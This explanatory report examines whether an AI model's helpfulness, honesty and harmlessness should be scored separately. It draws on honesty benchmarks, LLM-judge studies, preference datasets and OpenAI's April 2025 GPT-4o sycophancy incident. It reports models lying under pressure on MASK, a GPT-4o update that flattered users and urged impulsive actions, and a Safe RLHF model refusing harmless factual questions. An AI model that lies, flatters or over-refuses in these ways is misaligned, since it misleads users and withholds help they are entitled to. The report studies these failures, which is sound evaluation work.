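
Ren and colleagues used training compute as a rough measure of capability and found that it correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. By the formula above, the correlation between accuracy and honesty must then have been between −0.91 and −0.13. This is the best evidence that more truthful models are not necessarily more honest.

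But the scoring rule may exaggerate the gap. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they have a stable belief. The weaker model has stable beliefs on 50% of the propositions and the stronger one on 90%. They lie in 25% and 45% of all examples, so their honesty scores are 75 and 55. This could explain some of the negative correlation with compute. To check, an evaluator could count lies only among the examples where the model has a belief and makes a definite statement.

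### What the scores look like

Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished examples, gives these honesty scores, among others:

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 87.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 82.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.4 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9 |
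| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 46.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 42.6 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are poor evidence about the leading assistants of late 2026. The scores do show that models released within months of each other could differ by 50 points. Capability is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning.

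Small differences between models are less reliable. Llama 3.1 405B lied in 28.0% of the examples in the original paper and in 38.6% on the leaderboard. The prompt writers also tested their prompts on seven models from 2024 and looked for lies, so the examples may fit those models' weaknesses better than the weaknesses of later models.

A high MASK score can also come partly from caution. According to Scale Labs, between 25% and 35% of responses are evasive or come from a model without a clear belief, and all of these count as not lying. About an eighth of the examples ask the model to produce disinformation. Refusing such a request raises a model's honesty score and would also raise its score on a harmlessness test. If MASK and harmlessness scores rose together across models, this overlap would be one possible reason.

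### When a separate score is worth reporting

Designers of school and professional exams have long faced a similar choice, because test-takers want subscores for parts of an exam, such as mathematics or science, as well as a total score. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed guidelines under which a subscore should be reported only if it predicts the test-taker's true subscore better than the total does. The true subscore is the average the person would get over endless equivalent versions of that part. A subscore can fall short of this standard because a short set of questions gives a noisy score. The total draws on more questions, so it may predict the true subscore better.

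Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, derive the formula. They start from a crude prediction that gives everyone the average subscore, and then calculate what share of its squared error a better prediction removes. That share equals the squared correlation between the predictor and the true subscore. For the observed subscore, it is the subscore's reliability, r(sub), which is the correlation between two equivalent versions of the same test. For the total, it is the total's reliability times ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The subscore is worth reporting if

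r(sub) > ρ² × r(total)

In two invented cases, an evaluator gives many models equally long tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and adds up the three scores, each of which has a variance of 100 across the models.

In the case that passes, each score has a reliability of 0.80, and the true scores for any two properties correlate at 0.50. Each true score has a variance of 80, and each pair has a covariance of 40. The total has a true variance of 480 and an observed variance of 540, so its reliability is 0.89. The squared correlation between true honesty and the true total is 160² / (80 × 480) = 0.67. The total therefore removes 0.67 × 0.89 = 0.59 of the error in predicting honesty. The honesty score alone removes 0.80, so the evaluator should report honesty separately.

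The case that fails has shorter tests, with a reliability of 0.60, and true scores that correlate at 0.90. The same steps give a reliability of 0.81 for the total and a ρ² of 0.93. The total removes 0.75 of the error and the honesty score only 0.60, so the total is the better estimate of how honest a model is. To reverse this, the evaluator would have to raise the reliability of each test to about 0.90, which takes nearly six times as many questions.

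Real subscores often fail. On an exam for primary school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects, Sinharay and colleagues found that only the mathematics subscore passed (0.85 against 0.76). In a survey of 25 exams, 16 had no subscore that passed. Their rule of thumb is that a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correction for noise.

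*The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* (2017) shows how large that correction can be. On a Dutch university exam, the scores for factual knowledge and conceptual understanding correlated at 0.54, and their reliabilities were 0.52 and 0.58. Dividing 0.54 by √(0.52 × 0.58) gives 0.98, so the two parts measured almost the same thing, and both subscores failed. Similarly, a weak correlation between a short honesty test and a short safety test doesn't prove that the two properties are independent.

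Other methods can give different results. *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores* (Wedman and Lyrén, 2015) applied seven methods to a college admission test, and the number of subtests found adequate ranged from almost all to none. The paper recommends Haberman's method and an equivalent index because they have a solid theoretical basis.

No one appears to have published results of Haberman's test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The test would require all three scores, with their reliabilities, for the same set of models, which recent benchmarks don't always provide. *Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026) includes Urdu tests for each property, but its harmlessness results come from ready-made answers in an existing dataset, so they can't be matched with the models' scores for helpfulness and truthfulness.

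Another obstacle is that an AI evaluator may have only a few dozen models, while exam designers have thousands of test-takers. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's approach does not account for sampling variability. Sinharay (2019) shows how to add significance tests, which would be essential with so few models.

A long benchmark gives reliable scores only if the models differ enough. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that gets about half right has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, which is a variance of 2.5. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 2.5) = 0.98, and nearly any distinct property would be worth reporting separately. If the evaluator compares only close rivals, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability drops to 4 / (4 + 2.5) = 0.62. The same honesty test could therefore be worth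 reporting separately in a broad survey of models but not in a comparison of the top few.

### Variation across models and within one model

Even a strong positive correlation across models doesn't rule out a tradeoff within each model. In this invented example, a developer tunes cautious, default and eager versions of three models. Each cell gives the helpfulness score, then the harmlessness score.

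| Model | Cautious | Default | Eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30, 50 | 40, 40 | 50, 30 |
| Medium | 50, 70 | 60, 60 | 70, 50 |
| Large | 70, 90 | 80, 80 | 90, 70 |

Across the three default versions, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness is 1, because larger models are better at both. Across all nine versions, it is 0.6. Within each model, it is −1, because tuning that raises helpfulness by a point lowers harmlessness by a point.

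The covariance, which determines the sign of the correlation, splits into two parts:

covariance over all versions = covariance of the model averages + average covariance within models

Here that is 200 = 267 − 67, so the differences between models outweigh the tradeoff within them. A leaderboard that lists one version of each model can't show the tradeoff within models, however many models it covers.

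The average of the two scores is 40 for every version of the small model, 60 for the medium one and 80 for the large one. It ranks the three models correctly but does not show the effects of tuning. A combined score can therefore be a good guide for someone choosing among models but useless to a developer comparing two versions of the same model.

*Safetywashing* provides a real example with calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One common measure of calibration error had almost no correlation with accuracy, at 0.20 across chat models and 0.03 across base models, which have not had chat training. Yet calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in the chat models than in the base models, a difference that the correlations alone would not have revealed.

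Another measure, the Brier score, has the opposite problem. It adds calibration error to a term that reflects how well a model's predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. When researchers compare calibration methods on one model, the second term may change little, so the score can isolate calibration. Across chat models, however, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, so the two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order.

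Models with more training compute scored lower on MASK, but this negative correlation across models doesn't mean that making a particular model more capable makes it less honest. On the leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points higher when it reasoned before answering. The score for o3-mini was 49.7 at low reasoning effort and 46.8 at high effort, a difference within the margin of error.

The result of Haberman's test also depends on which versions are compared. With some measurement error added to the invented example, the test would reject both separate scores for the three default versions, because the total measures the same ranking with less noise. It would accept both scores for the three versions of any one model, because their true totals are identical and can't predict either property. An evaluator who suspects that tuning has traded one property for another therefore needs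 scores for several versions of the same model.

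## Judges and labels that merge several properties in one verdict

Haberman's test and the correlations across models use the separate scores as given, but scores from an LLM judge may be less separate than they look. Suppose helpfulness and honesty truly correlate at 0.50 across a set of models, and the judge adds to both scores a shared impression with half the variance of each true score. The measured correlation rises to (0.5 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, which makes a separate honesty score look more redundant than it is.

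The risk is greatest with a single-pass rubric. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a prompt of this kind, in which the judge scores each of two answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, then picks a winner, all in one reply.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) gives a reason to worry about such scores. It examined several judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares models' answers to difficult prompts. Scores on most of the criteria correlated with one another at more than 0.93. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criterion scores also explained less than 10% of the variation in its overall verdicts. High correlations alone don't prove that the judging is at fault, because a good answer may well be good in every respect. To test whether the judging is at fault, researchers have to keep the answers the same and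 change how the judge grades them.

### How the rest of a rubric changes a verdict

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), an August 2026 paper from Peking University and Tencent, describes such an experiment. Ideally, a judge's verdict on one criterion doesn't depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. If M is the judge, c the conversation, and R and R′ two lists that both include criterion r, then

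M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

Rubric interference is any departure from this rule. The researchers test for it in four ways:

- Expansion: they compare the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on it in the full list.
- Subsetting: they compare a short list with a longer one that contains it.
- Reordering: they shuffle the list.
- Noise injection: they add criteria that belong to unrelated conversations.

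The judges were four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers repeated a grading prompt with a different random seed, each judge gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so little of the disagreement between formats is due to chance.

The table shows the results of the expansion test. Each cell gives the share of single verdicts that were the same in both formats, followed by the share of samples in which every verdict was the same. HealthBench has medical conversations, each with a checklist whose items the judge marks as met or unmet. ResearchQA has scientific questions scored from 0 to 4 on each criterion. FLASK has general instructions scored from 1 to 5 on only three criteria.

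| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 81.9%, 22% | 77.4%, 22% | 72.0%, 41% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.4%, 34% | 76.8%, 23% | 72.2%, 41% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88.7%, 36% | 72.0%, 25% | 70.1%, 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3%, 8% | 71.1%, 12% | 60.9%, 24% |

The 36% for Qwen3 32B on HealthBench sounds worse than it is. The researchers used up to ten criteria per sample, and if 88.7% of verdicts match and the mismatches are random, only about 30% (0.887¹⁰) of samples with ten criteria will match completely. The 36% is also imprecise. The researchers set aside a tenth of the 500 HealthBench samples for testing, so it probably represents 18 of 50 samples, with a sampling error of about seven points.

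The FLASK result is more worrying for anyone who scores three properties at once, because about 30% of the Qwen judges' scores changed even though the list of criteria was short. Most changes were probably small, since the average difference was just under half a point on the five-point scale. Scores changed more with longer lists on ResearchQA, where the average change for Qwen3 32B rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, the number of criteria made almost no difference to how much that judge's scores changed.

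One FLASK example shows how a total can hide such changes. An assistant had to fill in a missing term about business ethics and gave a plausible but imprecise answer without a citation. When Qwen3 14B judged each criterion separately, it gave the answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. When it judged all three together in a single pass, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The total was 10 both times, even though the comprehension score rose by a point and the factuality score fell by one.

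Totals were generally somewhat more consistent between the two formats than individual scores. Across the four judges, individual FLASK scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.76 between formats, and totals at 0.77 to 0.85. A single pass therefore distorts the individual scores more than the totals, and the individual scores are the reason for using a rubric.

### A remedy, and the question of which verdict is right

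The paper's remedy is a training method called SARA. The judge first grades the full list of criteria, and a program splits its reply into one piece per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each piece with only that criterion in the prompt. Training moves the judge's word probabilities toward the copy's, so the judge learns to grade each criterion in a list as if it were the only one.

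The method often worked. On ResearchQA, it raised the share of fully matching samples from 22% to 59% for Qwen3 8B. But on HealthBench, Qwen3 32B stayed at 36%. The method also helped much less when the judge reasoned at length before answering. In that mode, Qwen3 14B improved from 22% to 29% on ResearchQA, compared with 23% to 52% in the ordinary mode. This is a serious limitation because many current judges reason first.

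SARA also assumes that separate verdicts are better, but the evidence for that is weak. Before training, 77.3% of Qwen3 8B's single-pass verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1's, compared with 72.9% of its separate verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, while the two larger Qwen models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more when they judged separately. After training, agreement for Qwen3 8B's single-pass verdicts fell to 73.1%. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can sometimes provide useful context, which their method would remove along with the interference.

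*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that repeatability and validity place no limit on each other, so a judge can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Agreement with existing labels is also weak evidence that a judge is correct, because the paper found that rules that ignored the property being judged reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

### Halo in essay scores

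Interference can widen the gap between scores, as it did in the business ethics example, whereas the halo effect narrows it. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their subordinates' physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more alike than seemed plausible.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 LLM judges from four companies for halo. The study covered 2,377 student essays, 1,400 in English and 977 in Portuguese. The Portuguese essays were practice for Brazil's national school exam and were marked on five competencies. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

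A judge's scores on different competencies will correlate even without halo, because good writers tend to do well on all of them. Sunkavalli therefore first fitted a statistical model of what each score should be:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the score falls in category k of the scale. It depends on the quality of the essay (θ), the severity of the judge (α), the difficulty of the competency (δ), the repetition (ρ, since each judge scored every essay at least three times) and the step up to that category (τ_k). The residual is the actual score minus the expected score. If a judge's residuals for an essay are usually all positive or all negative, they correlate across competencies. The average of these correlations measures halo. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges, with a mean of 0.26.

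In a test on 125 essays with the six cheapest judges, scoring each competency in its own call roughly halved the median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Sunkavalli added this test after registration and describes it as exploratory. The Claude Sonnet and Opus models already had less halo, at 0.15 to 0.22, so separate calls may help them less. All the judges also had to answer in at most 100 tokens (words or parts of words), so they could not reason before scoring.

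The halo that remained in separate calls can't have come from other scores in the same reply. A judge may form a similar overall impression each time it reads the essay. It may also be right about the essay when the other judges are wrong, and this measure would count that as halo too.

It is not yet clear whether LLM judges show more halo than people. They did in the registered comparison, but the margin was only 0.016 above the threshold, and the human scores came from different essays in a different language. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score two sets of the English essays on the same traits as two trained human raters. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters, and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge's halo exceeded the higher human figure on either set.

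That check may have been unfair to the people. The statistical model included 11 judges and only two human raters, so its estimate of an essay's quality depends mainly on the judges. A person who scores an essay higher or lower overall than the judges do will have residuals that all have the same sign, and will seem prone to halo. This would help explain why the same people's scores showed a halo of only 0.00 to 0.26 in a model without the judges. Sunkavalli regards the question as open until someone repeats the comparison with a registered design.

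Differences in harshness between judges were a larger problem in the audit than halo. On the Portuguese essays, all 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores, but the harshest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient judge's on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring each competency in a separate call would not correct a judge that is too harsh on all of them.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

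Neither study checked the two formats against human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did so in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, as part of a larger comparison of LLM judges with cheap classifiers. They had each of three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) decide about 5,000 criteria from nine test sets, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric per call.

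Only four of the 27 accuracy comparisons (three judges on nine test sets) showed a clear difference. Whole-rubric judging was more accurate than separate calls by about six points for Luna and Gemini on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. It was less accurate by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions, and by 4.5 points for Gemini on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies. The two formats were equivalent to within five points in 16 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive. Only the two gains on ELLIPSE remained significant in the main test after correction for the number of comparisons. So separate calls are not more accurate in general, even if they reduce halo.

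The format did change many individual verdicts. Some of that was noise, because these judges were less repeatable than the ones in the interference study:

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between formats | Verdicts that differ on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The reruns covered about a tenth of the material. On that tenth, the difference between formats exceeded the difference between reruns by 9.5 points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. Interference therefore affects recent judges too, although the runs in the two formats were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could have contributed to the difference between formats.

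Separate calls cost less than the number of requests suggests. Judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests but cost about 1.8 times as much for Luna ($1.84 against $1.01) and Gemini ($20.59 against $11.52). For DeepSeek the ratio was 1.2 as billed and 1.6 at list prices. Rao and Callison-Burch think costs rose less than requests mainly because a judge has to write out its reasoning for every criterion in either format. Some providers also charge less for the part of the prompt that every call repeats.

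Gemini's separate calls cost about 0.4 cents each, as did the average call in Sunkavalli's audit, which made 110,571 calls for about $460. At that price, grading 1,000 answers separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would cost about $12. That is a small expense for an evaluation, but the cost matters more in training, where a judge may have to score millions of answers.

### What carries over to helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

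None of these judge studies used a rubric for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. FLASK is the closest in form, since it has three broad criteria, including factuality. HealthBench criteria are narrower, and a judge can often settle them by checking whether the answer contains a particular piece of advice.

Halo may be a bigger problem for helpfulness and harmlessness than the essay results suggest. Essay competencies usually improve together, so halo exaggerates a pattern that is already there, but helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If a judge is impressed by a detailed answer to a dangerous request, halo would raise the answer's harmlessness score. A curt refusal would lose points for harmlessness because it is unhelpful. The scores would then understate the tradeoff the evaluator wants to detect. This is a prediction based on how halo works, and an evaluator could test it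 by grading a few hundred answers in both formats.

The harm from interference depends on how the evaluator uses the scores. On FLASK, the root-mean-square change in a Qwen3 32B score was about one point. If increases and decreases are equally likely, an average over 1,000 answers will move by only about 1 / √1000 = 0.03 points, too little to matter in most comparisons between models. But a consistent shift does not cancel out. For example, if one model writes more impressive answers than another, the halo effect could raise its honesty score on every question.

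Some properties are harder to judge than others. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, LLM judges agreed closely when scoring defense but much less when scoring harm. Reporting only their average agreement across dimensions would hide that the harm scores were less reliable.

Scoring each property in a separate call doesn't give the judge information it lacks. A judge that reads only the answer can't tell whether the model believes it, so a separate "honesty" score may still measure truthfulness or a modest tone. Human ratings can also fail to separate properties. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2 correlate at 0.94. Either correctness largely determines how helpful an answer is, or the raters did not keep the two apart, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

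### What a preference label leaves out

Preference labels record only which answer won, even when someone has scored the properties first. For example, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a public dataset that many developers of open models have used, by collecting answers from four different models to each of about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here meant knowing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty accordingly.

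Cui and colleagues trained one version of their reward model on the average of the four scores. An answer that scores 2 for honesty and 5 on the other three averages 4.25, while an answer that scores 4 on all four averages 4.00, so the reward model learns to score the less honest answer higher.

A later version of the dataset discards even more. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the developers of the chatbot Zephyr converted UltraFeedback into pairs for DPO training. They marked the answer with the highest GPT-4 score as "chosen" and picked one of the other three at random as "rejected".

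*Helpful or Safe?*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, tested what these labels reward. It rescored 500 random pairs with other reward models and counted how often each preferred the "chosen" answer:

| Scorer | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, general quality | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, general quality | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety only | 45.2% |

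The Skywork model was not trained on UltraFeedback, so its agreement with these labels can't come from training on them. The last two rows come from the same model, so the 29-point gap between them is probably due to the criterion and not to some other difference between models. The paper concludes that the labels are consistent with a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety, and do not reflect a universal standard of quality.

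The safety result is weaker evidence of a conflict than it may seem. Agreement of 45.2% is only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and the standard error with 500 pairs is 2.2 points (p = 0.033). The labels are nearly unrelated to the safety score and, if anything, slightly opposed to it. UltraFeedback's prompts also come from collections of ordinary instructions, questions and conversations. When the prompt asks for a recipe, for example, both answers are usually safe, so the difference in their safety scores may mean very little. A stronger test would use only prompts for which one answer is clearly more dangerous.

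Merging the scores into one label removed the information about honesty, but someone who suspects that the labels reward overconfident answers can still check the original honesty scores. They can't do the same for harmlessness, because it was not one of the four properties GPT-4 scored.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, found a similar pattern when predicting overall preferences from separate scores. Ten LLM judges each scored 2,000 UltraFeedback samples on one criterion. Truthfulness, instruction-following and clarity were among the most important criteria for predicting the overall preference, and honesty and harmlessness were among the least. The preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a child and a professor, not from real people. Sprejer and colleagues also measured importance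 by statistical significance rather than effect size. Still, if the pattern holds for real preferences, a model trained on them would get little reward for becoming more honest or harmless.

How training affects safety depends on the data and the model. *where do llm values come from*, a 2026 study, followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through its training. Two stages of imitating good answers made the model safer, and the DPO stage that followed made it less safe. The study links safety to refusals, so part of that drop could be a welcome fall in over-refusal.

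### Separate labels and separate reward models

Developers who label each property separately can also keep the labels apart during training. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and kept the two sets of labels apart in training. The crowdworkers didn't have to weigh one property against the other. They agreed with one another more often this way, on 69.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of the safety comparisons, against 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

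From these labels the researchers trained a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The assistant then learned to

maximize the average of r, subject to the average of C ≤ d

where d is the highest acceptable cost. To solve this, training maximizes

average r − λ × (average C − d)

and adjusts λ along the way. While the assistant is too harmful, λ rises and safety counts for more. Once the assistant is within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. A fixed weighted sum would keep the same λ throughout, whether or not the assistant was already safe enough. After three rounds of this training, Alpaca 7B, a small early assistant, had improved on both properties.

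The limit applies to the average cost, so some answers can be very harmful if enough others are safe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model will stay within the limit.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) compared training on separate labels with training on one merged preference, using several Llama models. The models trained on separate labels did significantly better. But the study used Safe RLHF with the separate labels and ordinary reinforcement learning with the merged ones, so the training method may account for part of the gain.

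Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness can also miss some failures. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, the Safe RLHF model scored well for harmlessness but often refused harmless factual questions. Honesty had no label, so a confident falsehood that seemed helpful and harmed nobody could still earn a high reward.

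## When separate scores change a deployment decision

Scoring each property separately takes extra work, and a deployer (a person or company that puts an assistant to use) may gain nothing from it. If one assistant is better than another on all three properties, the deployer would choose it whether they saw the average or the three scores. A separate score helps with the decision only if it could plausibly change what the deployer does.

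That can happen under any of these conditions:

- The deployer sets a floor for one property, and a model with a good combined score might miss it.
- The deployer's weights differ from those in the combined score by enough to change which model wins.
- The deployer can repair or restrict the assistant, and the right measure depends on which property failed.

If none of them holds, the extra figures may interest a researcher, but the deployer will do the same thing with or without them.

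Separate scores can help a team choose the right repair, even when there is only one model to consider. Suppose a bank's assistant gets a poor combined score. If it invents interest rates, the bank can connect it to the current rate table. If it helps customers fake their payslips, the bank can block such requests or limit the assistant to questions about existing accounts. If it refuses ordinary mortgage questions, the rate table won't help and more blocking would make the problem worse.

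### Three deployers and three models

The three single-property models in *H3Fusion* suit different deployers. A deployer who chooses by the published average would pick the safe model, which gives harmful answers to a third of the dangerous questions. That model ranks second of the three on every property. It has the best average because its win rate is far above the truthful model's and its rate of answers flagged as harmful is well below the helpful model's.

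A school that accepts a flagged rate of at most 10% can only pick the truthful model, which has a rate of 3.2%. The other two exceed the limit by more than 20 points. But the truthful model is so unhelpful that the school might reasonably decide to use none of the three.

A company that screens prompts with its own filter, and wants only helpfulness from the model, picks the helpful one. It still needs the flagged rate to know how good the filter must be. If the filter catches a share *c* of dangerous prompts, and the prompts it misses are typical, the share of dangerous prompts that end in a harmful answer is

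46% × (1 − c)

The filter must catch 78% of dangerous prompts to bring this down to 10%, and 93% to match the truthful model's 3.2%. With the safe model, catching 70% would be enough to meet the 10% limit. A strict filter also blocks some harmless prompts. The helpful model's win rate is less than seven points above the safe model's, so a little over-blocking could eliminate that advantage.

Changing the weights does not always change the choice. If a deployer gives helpfulness a share *w* of the total weight and splits the rest equally between truthfulness and safety, the safe model wins for any *w* between 27% and 58%. A deployer who cares about helpfulness twice as much as either of the other properties (*w* = 50%) would make the same choice as one who uses only the plain average.

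A combined capability score can hide which current model is better for a particular job, and whether any model is good enough for it. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in one index. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A software company that relied on the combined index could pick the weaker model for its purpose. Epoch also tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* An employer with the same standard would leave those tasks with people, however the models ranked.

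### Priorities that depend on the application

*Position* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), another version of *Prioritization First, Principles Second*, argues that no fixed order of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness suits every use. Someone who asks about weaknesses in a computer system may want the technical details to fix them or to attack the system. A doctor's honest answer can distress the patient. Expert users may want helpfulness and honesty more than strict harmlessness, while vulnerable users often need harmlessness more.

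The right order of priorities can also depend on how many people an answer reaches. Huang and colleagues suggest that an assistant helping one person with a research question can put helpfulness and honesty first, but that a system writing news summaries for the public must give more weight to avoiding harm from misinformation. Priorities can shift within one task. In their example of financial advice, helpfulness matters most while a client explores goals, but honesty about risk takes priority when the client invests.

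If Huang and colleagues are right, a developer can't choose one set of weights that serves every customer, and customers need the separate scores to apply their own. But their argument offers a deployer little beyond that, because they leave the question of how much weight each priority should get to future work. The order alone can lead to poor choices. A school that put harmlessness strictly first, as they recommend for education, would choose the truthful *H3Fusion* model, which is the least helpful of the three. A writing service that put helpfulness strictly first would choose the helpful model, which is the least safe. The safe model would never be chosen under a strict order, because it doesn't have the best score on any measure.

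Setting a floor, or minimum standard, for each score avoids both outcomes. If a deployer requires a win rate of at least 50% and a flagged rate of at most 35%, only the safe model qualifies. Some of the priority orders that Huang and colleagues describe resemble floors. In creative work they rank harmlessness last but have it set "safety bounds", and in education they rank honesty about the AI's abilities last but call it the foundation.

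### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". So the update mainly made the model less honest, and it could also harm people in distress.

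The update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes favor agreeable answers in their feedback.

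OpenAI had put the update through several kinds of checks before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | Stood in for usefulness to users |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No problem reported | Could block a release |
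| Hallucination and deception tests | False or misleading statements | No result reported | Mostly tracked progress |
| A/B test | Feedback and usage from a small share of users | Users seemed to like it | Decisive |
| Expert testing | Conversations with experienced model designers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Overruled |

Some of the experts worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy in their testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The launch process did not yet include that work, so no launch test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

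By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that day it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or an expert's judgment. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

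### Whether a sycophancy score would have stopped the release

A separate sycophancy score would probably have stopped or delayed the update if OpenAI had decided in advance what result was unacceptable. The fault was large enough to become clear within about two days of ordinary use, so a reasonable test had a good chance of finding it. A bad score would also have greatly strengthened the case of the people who had doubts, because they had only their impressions and the other numbers were good.

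Without a limit set in advance, the score might well not have changed the decision. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches, and it could have used a new sycophancy test the same way. Merging the score into an overall result would have reduced its influence further. A 20-point drop on a sycophancy test that counted for 5% of an average would have lowered the average by one point, which a small gain elsewhere could have offset.

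The test could also have missed part of the problem. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also found that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. A test that scores single replies to new users would not detect either effect.

The episode is weaker evidence against averaging than it may seem. OpenAI did not base the release on one number, and splitting up an average could not have revealed the sycophancy, because nobody had measured it. Merging did play a part in training, which used a weighted mix of rewards, and in the A/B test, where a thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer but not why. Asking those users to rate honesty separately might not have helped much, since people can't easily tell flattery from sincere praise.

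### Separate figures in later launches

In OpenAI's account, usefulness and harm had separate tests, while hallucination and deception carried less weight. Under the changes OpenAI announced, problems with honesty alone could block a launch, at least on paper. This makes honesty a minimum requirement, though whether a model meets it may be a matter of judgment. A requirement applied by judgment can catch problems that no test covers yet, as expert testers nearly did in April 2025, but it gives outsiders no number to compare with a limit.

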